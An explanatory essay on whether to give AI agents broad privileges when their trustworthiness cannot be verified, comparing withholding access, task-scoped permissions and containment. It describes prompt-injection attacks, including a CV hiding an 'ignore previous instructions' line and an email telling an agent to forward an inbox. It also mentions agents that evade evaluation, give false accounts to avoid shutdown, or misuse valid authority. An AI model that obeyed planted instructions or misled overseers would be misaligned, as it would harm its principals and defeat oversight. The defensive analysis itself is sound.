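# Privileged Access for AI Agents Whose Trustworthiness Cannot Yet Be Verified

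## What access an AI agent receives and what it means to trust it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human supervision. Organisations use agents to write software, manage calendars, analyse security data and approve purchases, all of which require access. An agent that arranges meetings has to read a calendar, and one that pays suppliers has to use the accounts system. An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. The principal gives the agent *privileges* (or permissions), which are rights to perform specific operations on specific resources, such as reading a file or approving a payment. Some agents hold *system-level privileges*, which are broad privileges that let them change a computer system itself, its data or other users' access.

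No available test can establish how an agent will use privileged access. Some therefore argue that giving an agent broad access amounts to giving it to an unvetted person, and that principals should withhold it. Others would limit the agent's permissions to what its current task requires, adjust them as evidence about the agent comes in, or grant broad access and rely on accountability and recovery afterwards. Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from computer security and is decades older than AI agents.

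### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

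The model only produces text. The surrounding software holds the passwords and opens the files, so it can carry out or refuse any tool request the model makes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the permission decision, never as the decision itself.

What an agent can access depends on its tools. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can touch. According to Bolin, this sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits. A description of the model is therefore not much help in determining what an agent can do, and anyone assessing this has to examine every tool attached to it.

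Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, also goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model produces its next action from that combined text. Codex carries the conversation history from one request to the next, shortening it once it grows too long, and many agents also keep a longer-term memory. Something the agent read early in its work can therefore still affect an action much later.

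### Whose access the agent uses

To open a file or send a payment, an agent presents a credential, such as a password, key or digital token, to the system that controls the resource. The organisation may give the agent a credential for its own account, which administrators can restrict, monitor and close without affecting other users. It may instead let the agent act under an employee's identity, with that employee's permissions. Or it may give the agent a key that other programs also use.

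Shared keys are the crudest arrangement. As Surapani and colleagues explain, anyone with a fixed key can get in, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief who has copied the key. Tokens that a user delegates to an agent are better because they have a defined scope, but that scope is coarse. For example, a permission to send email does not specify the recipient, subject, or task.

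Organisations differ in the identities they give agents. *Who owns AI agent access?*, from Help Net Security, reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. The survey found that 52% of organisations had agents use an identity belonging to the application or the running program, 43% used shared or generic accounts, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity. The figures overlap because many organisations use more than one of these arrangements. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), the Alliance's announcement of the survey, reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The Alliance also reported that nearly three quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they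 need.

These are respondents' opinions about their own organisations, and nobody audited their answers. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) notes that Aembit commissioned the survey. Aembit sells access-management software, so it has an interest in the finding that access is badly managed. Still, the Cloud Security Alliance found something similar in a separate survey with another vendor, Strata, in which 44% of organisations used or planned to use fixed keys for their agents.

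### Identity, permission and trustworthiness

People mean quite different things when they say they "trust" an agent. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* establishes what the requester may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already defined these two separately. *Trustworthiness* is whether the agent will use the rights it is given well.

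An organisation can verify an agent's identity and authority without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. When a purchasing agent sends a payment order, the bank can confirm cryptographically that the order came from that agent, and a policy table can show that the agent may approve payments of that size. Neither check establishes whether the payment should be made. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority.

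This can happen without an intruder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require restarts. The agent's identity is genuine and its permissions cover the change, but no sensible administrator would want the result. The guidance, issued jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also warns that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, which makes it hard to establish their trustworthiness by watching them in tests.

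Authorisation is difficult to specify. When a user writes "summarize and send the report", someone or something has to turn that goal into a list of permitted operations, recipients and files. Once a principal has written the list, ordinary software can enforce it, but no such list can show how the agent will behave within its limits.

The term *zero trust* can mislead here. It is a security approach that checks every request and never assumes an actor is safe because it is already inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. The checks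 can take past behaviour into account, such as departures from normal usage, but they concern authentication and authorisation, so an authorised agent that makes a bad payment of an ordinary size at an ordinary hour would pass.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, requires no judgement about trustworthiness because it works the same way for a faulty program as for a hostile one. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper includes it among eight design principles, stating that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misused a privilege.

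Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but less reasonable for an agent that picks its own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do.

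Excess privilege is dangerous even in a program that has no aims and no obvious bug. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the operation, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

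The user could not have done this directly. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which authority it was using at a given moment. A *confused deputy* is a program like this one, with more authority than its user, that somebody induces to use that authority on the user's behalf. Hardy adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission.

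AI agents are prone to a version of this problem that is harder to fix. In *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. In a hidden line of the CV, a candidate tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has used the recruiter's authority to approve their own interview.

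Database software once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C argues that this fix may never be available for language models, because they process a prompt as one stream of text and predict what comes next, with no built-in boundary between an instruction and a document. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark which passages are data, but this makes attacks harder without ruling them out. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". When planning for an attack, a designer should ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can use.

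### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical scenario that combines these weaknesses. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. The agent now has *standing access*, which is permission that stays in force between tasks until someone removes it. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and accept its actions without checking them.

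An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the system records each action under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

Authentication worked in this case, and so did authorisation, in the narrow sense that the agent's permissions covered the contracts and the payments. The attacker never had to alter the model, so the organisation would still have lost the money even if the model alone had passed a test before deployment. In practice, trustworthiness is a property of the whole system of model, tools, memory and accounts, and that system can change after the test. The agencies recommend never granting an agent broad or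 unrestricted access, but this has drawbacks that need separate discussion.

### Likelihood and size of harm

Security specialists usually divide risk into how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Booth and colleagues remind organisations to assess both before they adopt a security measure. In the simplest form,

expected harm = p × L

where p is the probability that the agent causes a given harm over some period, whether by mistake, through an attacker or in pursuit of a goal its principal does not share, and L is the size of the loss if it does. Verification aims to establish p. It seeks *assurance*, meaning evidence that justifies confidence in how a system will behave under stated conditions. Limits on access reduce L by shrinking the *blast radius*, the most damage an actor could do with the access it can reach.

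An invented example shows why the distinction matters when p is unknown. Suppose a payments agent can reach $1,000,000, and the best estimate of its chance of losing all of it in a year is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The expected loss is then between $100 and $100,000, a range too wide to guide a decision. If the bank caps the agent's total payments for the year at $5,000, the expected loss over the same range of probabilities is between 50 cents and $500. Even if the agent is certain to fail, the principal loses no more than $5,000 in payments. The cap limits the loss even though the principal knows no more than before about whether the agent is trustworthy.

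Small risks also accumulate over many tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act over 10,000 tasks is about 63%. Attackers can increase the risk by looking for the circumstances in which an agent fails and reproducing them.

The two quantities are partly linked. Removing a tool can lower p as well as L, because an attacker might have used that tool to reach the agent. A filter that catches some injected text lowers p but doesn't show what p is. The permissions that determine L also determine much of the agent's usefulness. For example, a purchasing agent limited to $5,000 a year is safe mainly because it can buy very little.

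## The case for withholding broad access from agents nobody can vet

A principal who cannot estimate how likely an agent is to cause harm can still decide how much the agent is able to reach. The most cautious policy is to keep broad access away from agents until somebody can show how they will use it. The argument for this policy compares an agent to an *insider*, a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems:

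1. An agent can do anything its privileges permit, whoever or whatever is steering it.
2. No available method establishes how an agent will use those privileges.
3. Organisations do not knowingly give broad access to people they cannot vet.
4. When deciding on access, an agent that nobody can vet is relevantly like a person whom nobody has vetted.
5. Granting an agent broad access is therefore equivalent to admitting an unvetted insider, and organisations should not do it.

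The opening premise is close to true by definition. An agent might delete a customer database because of its own mistake, text planted by an attacker or a goal that nobody intended, but it uses the same credentials and causes the same loss in each case. The claim that no method can establish how an agent will behave is empirical, and better testing could make it false. The claim about organisations describes ordinary practice, at least in banks and government departments. Most of the dispute is about the comparison between agents and people.

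### Why organisations can tolerate trusted employees

Checks before hiring are a small part of what makes an employee safe to trust. A payroll clerk may be technically able to pay herself twice, but a colleague reconciles the accounts each month, a manager has to approve unusual payments, and the clerk knows she could be fired and perhaps jailed for theft. She may also think it wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations can delegate so much authority to insiders because this whole system surrounds them. Much of it works outside technical access control. An employee with both the ability and the formal permission to do something may still hold back because it would breach a professional duty or because someone senior ought to decide.

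Some of these safeguards translate into software. Separation of duties, which stops one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone, can become a rule that a second party must approve it. A written procedure can become a policy that a machine enforces, and a supervisor's intervention can become a step at which a person authorises the action. In Shajari's view, other safeguards have no straightforward equivalent. An agent does not respond to career prospects or reputation, does not face the penalties people face, and does not inherently have professional responsibility. If an email late on a Friday asked the payroll clerk to change every employee's bank details, she would probably phone someone, but an organisation cannot assume that an agent would recognise such a situation as exceptional and limit itself.

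Organisations also rely on people acting slowly and wanting to avoid the embarrassment of breaking something. An engineer who wants to delete an important database usually has to ask a colleague to approve it, which gives both of them time to notice a mistake. An agent can issue many commands in the time that conversation takes, and it doesn't lose standing among colleagues when a command goes wrong.

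This argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how much each safeguard contributes. Most of the restraint on employees carries over to agents if it comes mainly from approvals and separation of duties, but little does if it comes mainly from conscience and the fear of dismissal. The argument also depends heavily on the word "inherently". Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a well-trained agent might well question the Friday email, but the employer has no reliable way to know beforehand whether it would. The law can punish the people who build and run agents, which gives those people, but not the agent, a reason to be careful.

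Shajari proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence about it changes, and does not conclude that organisations should keep agents out. People who favour quite different policies can accept the missing safeguards as a reason for caution.

### The six agencies' guidance

Government security agencies come closest to recommending outright that organisations withhold broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

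The agencies sort the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its function requires, as the procurement agent did. More ordinary examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. This class also includes stolen credentials.

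Design and configuration risks come from how people assemble a system. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets, adds another company's scheduling component without proper review, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Little separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

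In the scenario for behaviour risks, an agent installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions cover both tasks, so it does both, destroying records that investigators might need. Behaviour risks also include agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions, give false information about their actions to avoid being shut down, or develop abilities their designers did not foresee.

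Structural risks come from connections between agents. The agencies give an example in which no single bug causes the failure. A small coordination flaw makes several agents replan and hand tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. Accountability risks come from the same complexity. When planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a wrong payment, investigators may be unable to tell which of them caused the error, and rerunning the same prompt may produce a different action.

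The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give several reasons for their caution. Current security evaluations capture real conditions only in part, and small changes in wording can alter their results. The agencies conclude that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" where such gaps exist. Governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, a point Shajari also makes. Standards and security tools are immature. An attacker who compromises an agent can use it as an insider threat, stealing data or disabling defences through its legitimate access while it appears to work normally. The US National Security Agency, one of the six agencies, adds in its announcement that generative AI typically requires a person to validate its output, whereas developers build agents to operate autonomously (NSA, 2026).

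The guidance carries weight because six agencies with access to threat intelligence agreed on it, but it is still expert judgement. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures for how often agents cause harm or how much harm the guidance would prevent. They leave each organisation to decide which tasks are low-risk and advise it to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A strict reading of the guidance would rule out many email assistants, since most people's email contains something sensitive.

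The detailed recommendations are also more permissive than the headline advice. The agencies describe how to control high-impact actions, such as by requiring human approval and issuing credentials only when an agent needs them. They recommend deploying agents in phases and expanding their access and autonomy as operators learn about them. In their introduction, they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where few tasks are low-risk. They present their caution as provisional, advising organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until evaluation and security practice mature.

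### Nadella's argument and Microsoft's draft code

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells agents, also compares models to insiders. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he writes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output in the same way to particular training data or particular *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies are nevertheless giving models access to their most sensitive data and letting them take critical actions. Nadella would treat these models as insider risks, without assuming that they are malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

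Nadella concludes from this that models should be contained. The controls on what a model can access must sit outside the model, and the organisation using it must set them independently. Designers should assume from the start that an attacker has compromised the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's own account. Nadella also wants continuous testing of the whole system, including its failures, and prompt disclosure of incidents. Models can check one another, but this may only result in one opaque system monitoring another. Nadella insists that models show their reasoning but does not consider it dependable, because nobody knows how to make a model's account of itself consistently faithful.

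Nadella thus accepts most of the premises of the unvetted-insider argument without accepting that organisations should withhold access. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) reports Nadella telling an audience in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely adds that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and delegated authority are separate questions. He sees this as a reason to adopt agents the way a bank hires staff, not to slow adoption. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) predicted that thriving organisations would treat AI as a teammate rather than a threat, but also warned that some agents might become "double agents".

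Microsoft is also trying to influence how its own models behave. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft means the 37-page draft to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Among other requirements, models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The last rule responds to the worry that a model will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The code fits the aim in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* of building advanced systems that tend to specialise in a domain and work within limits,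 without a high degree of autonomy.

A code of this kind is the nearest thing an agent has to professional duty. If training on it succeeds, harm becomes less likely, while Nadella's external controls mainly limit how large the harm can be. But the code records only what the developer wants from the model, so a customer deciding whether to give the model access to the accounts system cannot tell from the code what it will do. Nadella makes the same point about the industry in general, writing that an organisation using a model is still responsible, whatever assurances the provider gives.

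### Full autonomy and system-wide permissions

Researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, have made a related argument for limiting how much control people give up. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, selects tools and their inputs, and decides whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and that developers should stop short of the top level and keep people in charge.

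The paper illustrates the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People checked the report against other warning systems and found the error. The example shows that human checks can prevent a disaster, but the paper's general claim rests on an analysis of values and risks, not on measured harm at each level.

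Autonomy is distinct from access, and the case against one does not necessarily apply to the other. A fully autonomous agent in a sealed test environment can do very little damage, while a simple script with an administrator's password can erase a company's records. The two become linked when an agent writes its own code, because it is no longer confined to approved tools and the only real limits on it are those of its environment.

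Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, objects to the access itself. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, books tickets, puts the date in a calendar and messages the user's friends. It would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages, which Whittaker compared to root permission, or unrestricted control of a device. The agent would probably have to read the data unencrypted, and would almost certainly send it to a remote server for processing. She warned that such access would break down the barrier between applications and the operating system.

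Whittaker's objection applies even to a perfectly obedient agent. Such an agent would collect in one place information that separate applications had kept apart, so an intruder who gained control of the agent would have access to all of it. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but it cannot keep the message from an agent that reads it on the recipient's screen. The friends who wrote those messages may never have agreed to let an agent read them. Whittaker leads an organisation whose product depends on that privacy, but the technical point holds regardless. It applies most strongly to assistants that work across a whole device, and hardly at all to an agent with a single narrow tool.

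### Is an agent really like an unvetted insider?

Nobody fully verifies people either. References and criminal records cover only the past, and some people with spotless records go on to steal. An organisation that required proof of future conduct before granting broad access could not appoint any system administrators. An agent may even compare well with a person, since a developer can put the same model through thousands of trials and no employer can do that with an applicant.

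Defenders of the comparison can reply that a person's record comes from real jobs with real temptations, whereas trials are staged, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during them. More importantly, employers also rely on supervision and the threat of sanctions, which still restrain people when vetting fails. The argument is therefore stronger if it does not assume that human vetting works well. Agents lack both reliable vetting and several of the safeguards that make up for poor vetting in people.

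Ordinary software is a harder case, because organisations run it with very high privileges and rarely verify it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how little an inspection may reveal. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and the working compiler would keep adding the secret password with no trace of it in any source code.

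Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely write themselves, and that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. Yet almost every organisation, including hospitals and banks, runs code it did not entirely write. If a lack of verification were reason enough to withhold privileges, organisations would have to withhold them from operating systems as well as agents.

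The usual answer is that conventional software is more predictable. Shajari notes that a conventional application typically carries out a fairly stable set of operations, while an agent chooses its actions and changes its plans as it runs. Nadella draws a contrast with conventional programs, whose faulty code engineers can generally find and repair after a failure. Thompson suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote a program than a statement that it was clean. That advice is less useful for a model, because its developers do not write its behaviour line by line, and even an honest developer can release a model with faults that nobody put there. These are differences of degree, though. Organisations have accepted unverified programs in privileged positions when they had long experience of them and someone to repair them. A defender of withholding access therefore cannot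 rely on the lack of verification alone, and has to argue that agents do not yet warrant the same treatment.

Nor does unverified mean untrustworthy. Being unable to establish the probability of harm is not evidence that the probability is high. Suppose that an agent would bring its principal a benefit B each year, to set against the expected harm of p × L. If the principal cares only about the average result, granting access is worthwhile when

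p < B / L

If the payments agent that could reach $1,000,000 saves $20,000 of staff time a year, the principal breaks even at a 2% annual chance of losing the full amount. That lies within the estimated range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so the estimate doesn't show whether to grant or refuse access. The case for refusing also assumes that the principal should give extra weight to the worst plausible outcome. This is reasonable when the loss would be irreversible, would ruin the organisation, or would fall on customers who had no say. It is much less reasonable when the loss would be small. If the agent could lose at most $20,000 and still saved $20,000 a year, the principal would break even in a year when it lost the full amount.

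Agents should also be easier to control than people in some ways, because an operator can copy an agent and test the copy, restore an earlier version, and record every command it sends. But restoring an earlier version does not reverse a payment or make a leaked file secret again. Records help only if somebody can interpret them in time, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and produce logs too large and repetitive to be of much use.

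Running many copies of one agent adds a further risk, because the copies share the same faults. A hundred employees differ in temperament and experience, so a trick that fools one of them will probably not fool them all. Suppose instead that an organisation runs a hundred copies of one agent, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of all hundred failing is negligible, but if every failure comes from a single shared fault, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of all hundred failing together. An organisation that could survive one failure might not survive a hundred at once. An attacker can increase the risk by practising on another copy of the same model until an attack works. Nadella wants organisations to avoid relying on any one model for an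 important outcome, which helps to the extent that different models have different faults.

An agent is easier to inspect and restart than an unvetted person, but harder to deter and more likely to fail in many places at once, so the comparison between them is inexact. Even where it holds, it supports limited access rather than total exclusion. Organisations routinely admit people they have not vetted, such as a visiting electrician who is given a badge for one floor and an escort to the fuse box. Agents suit such limits better than people do in one respect, because they can request permission for each of a thousand records, which most people would find too tedious to keep doing.

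## The case for granting only the permissions each task needs

An organisation that refuses to give an agent broad access can still grant it only the permissions each task needs. Supporters of this approach argue that an agent with narrow enough access need not be trustworthy, because it cannot misuse a credential it never receives. Noyan adds in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that this holds regardless of how the agent reasons or how well it evades detection. The approach reduces L, the size of the possible loss, without requiring an estimate of p.

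Organisations rarely limit people this tightly. An accounts clerk usually holds every permission that accounts clerks might need, because changing them for each task would take staff time. Noyan (2026) argues in a follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, that this reason does not apply to agents. An agent's task already arrives as text that a program can read, so software can work out the necessary permissions in milliseconds.

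### From the task to the expired credential

Before the agent does anything, a program, which may be a small classifier or a separate language model, reads the user's request and predicts which permissions the task will require. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that makes this prediction before any repository text or tool output is available, so text that an attacker has planted in the repository cannot influence it. The software that hosts the agent validates the prediction and uses it to limit the agent's permissions for the whole task.

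The prediction has to become rules that a machine can enforce. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and set conditions on its *arguments*, the values that go into a call. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send email only to one address. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the permissions that online services already offer, arranges them in a hierarchy, computes the least permissive set that covers the task and asks the user to approve it. Whichever method an organisation uses, the agent's *effective authority*, what it may do at a given moment, should stay within its *authority ceiling*, the most that its principal will ever let it do.

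A credential service then issues *just-in-time credentials*, which are keys or tokens that cover one task or action and expire when it is done. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that the agent keep the same identity across tasks, so that administrators can track it and shut it down, while its extra rights remain temporary.

Software outside the model checks every tool call against the rules. In Progent, a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can look for another way to finish the task. Because the check is ordinary code, an email cannot persuade it to allow a forbidden call. But developers may have to add the check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the common agent frameworks it audited control which tools an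 agent has but do not authorise each call by default.

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent, and should pass on only a subset of its own rights. In symbols,

sub-agent's authority ⊆ parent's effective authority ⊆ authority ceiling

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". When a CapScope agent creates a sub-agent, its request states the sub-agent's role, its subtask and the rights it should have. The parent model thus proposes how much authority to hand over, but the sub-agent can only derive its rights from the limit that the host set at the start.

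At the end of the task, the system revokes any permissions that have not yet expired. Checking each call does not remove these leftover permissions, and *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the permissions agents keep after using them, treats the two as different properties. An agent that read a customer database in its first step may still have permission to read it an hour later, even if the system judged every call correctly. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

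### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can narrow an agent's privileges: the tool, the call, the argument, the data and the delegation. Limits on tools determine whether a procurement agent has the payment tool at all. Limits on calls let it use the tool once, after it has matched an invoice to an order. Limits on arguments fix the recipient and the amount. Limits on data determine which records the agent sees in the contract files, such as one vendor's contract. Limits on delegation determine how much of this access a sub-agent can receive.

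Limiting only which tools an agent can use works less well than also limiting the arguments it can pass to them. Shi and colleagues compared Progent, which does both, with a filter that only picked the agent's tools in advance. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. The filter had to allow every use of a tool or none, so it either left the attacker a tool to exploit or removed one the agent needed.

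### The procurement agent with task-level permissions

Suppose the procurement agent from the six agencies' scenario receives one task: pay invoice 4471 from Hartley Paper, for $4,200, if it matches purchase order 881. The company, figures and permissions in this example are invented.

| Resource | Broad standing access | Access for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and orders | Read and edit all | Read invoice 4471 and order 881 |
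| Contracts | Read and edit all | Read the Hartley Paper contract |
| Vendor bank details | Read and edit all | None; the payment system uses the account on file |
| Payments | Approve any payment from an account holding $1,000,000 | Approve one payment of up to $4,200 to Hartley Paper |
| Email | Read the whole mailbox and write to anyone | Send one message to Hartley Paper's address on file |
| Sub-agents | Pass on any of these rights | Pass on the right to read the invoice and the order |
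| Duration | Until someone removes it | One hour, or until the payment goes through |

With standing access, an attacker could cause payment losses of up to $1,000,000 and also rewrite contracts. If the agent had access for this task alone, the attack in the agencies' scenario would fail, and the largest possible payment loss would be $4,200. Even that money would go to Hartley Paper's existing account, so an attacker could collect it only by controlling the vendor or by changing its bank details through some other route.

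But this limit applies only to a single task. If the agent pays 200 invoices of this size a month and an attacker finds a way to submit false tasks, the organisation could lose $840,000 a month, nearly as much as the original amount. The authority ceiling therefore also needs to cap total payments. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many authorised actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in existing systems.

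Narrow access also stops the agent from handling small surprises. If Hartley Paper adds a $60 delivery charge, the agent cannot pay the corrected invoice, look through the mailbox for an explanation or ask the warehouse what arrived. Someone has to extend the agent's permissions or finish the job.

### Who has to enforce the limits

No single company controls every place where a system can apply these limits. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents lists least privilege as the first of ten principles. In its version, an agent's permissions should change with its task, and any increase should require explicit authorisation.

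Under this principle, developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity, and define which actions are always prohibited. To detect attempts to gain privileges, they should also build in checks before each tool call and limits on how often an agent can call a tool. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, should adapt the permissions to their own setting, require fresh authorisation for actions outside the permitted scope, and keep the agent from having excessive control of the computer it runs on. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Whoever controls the finished product is responsible for keeping the agent inside such an environment.

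The developer of an open-source agent cannot stop a user from running it with full control of a laptop, so deployers have to take on some of these duties. The contributors describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement about agents, but note that it is not yet an enforceable regulation and that their findings are exploratory. Their agreement shows what experts recommend, but tests are needed to show that least privilege works.

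### Progent's results against injected instructions

Shi and colleagues designed Progent for agents that find out what a task involves only as they carry it out. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. At first, Progent allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. A language model then proposes rules that let the agent read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model proposes a tighter rule that allows posts only to that name.

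One of the emails the agent reads next contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent tries to comply, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

Proposals that add permissions need more care than proposals that remove them. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, a proposed policy P′ is a narrowing when

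A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by a fixed procedure, makes the comparison. An attacker who fools the language model still has to get the expansion past whoever approves it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material that banking, travel, Slack and office agents read. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, while the agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% with the initial policy and no later updates. It fell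 to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some other models resisted most of the attacks without Progent, but adding it still lowered the attack success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

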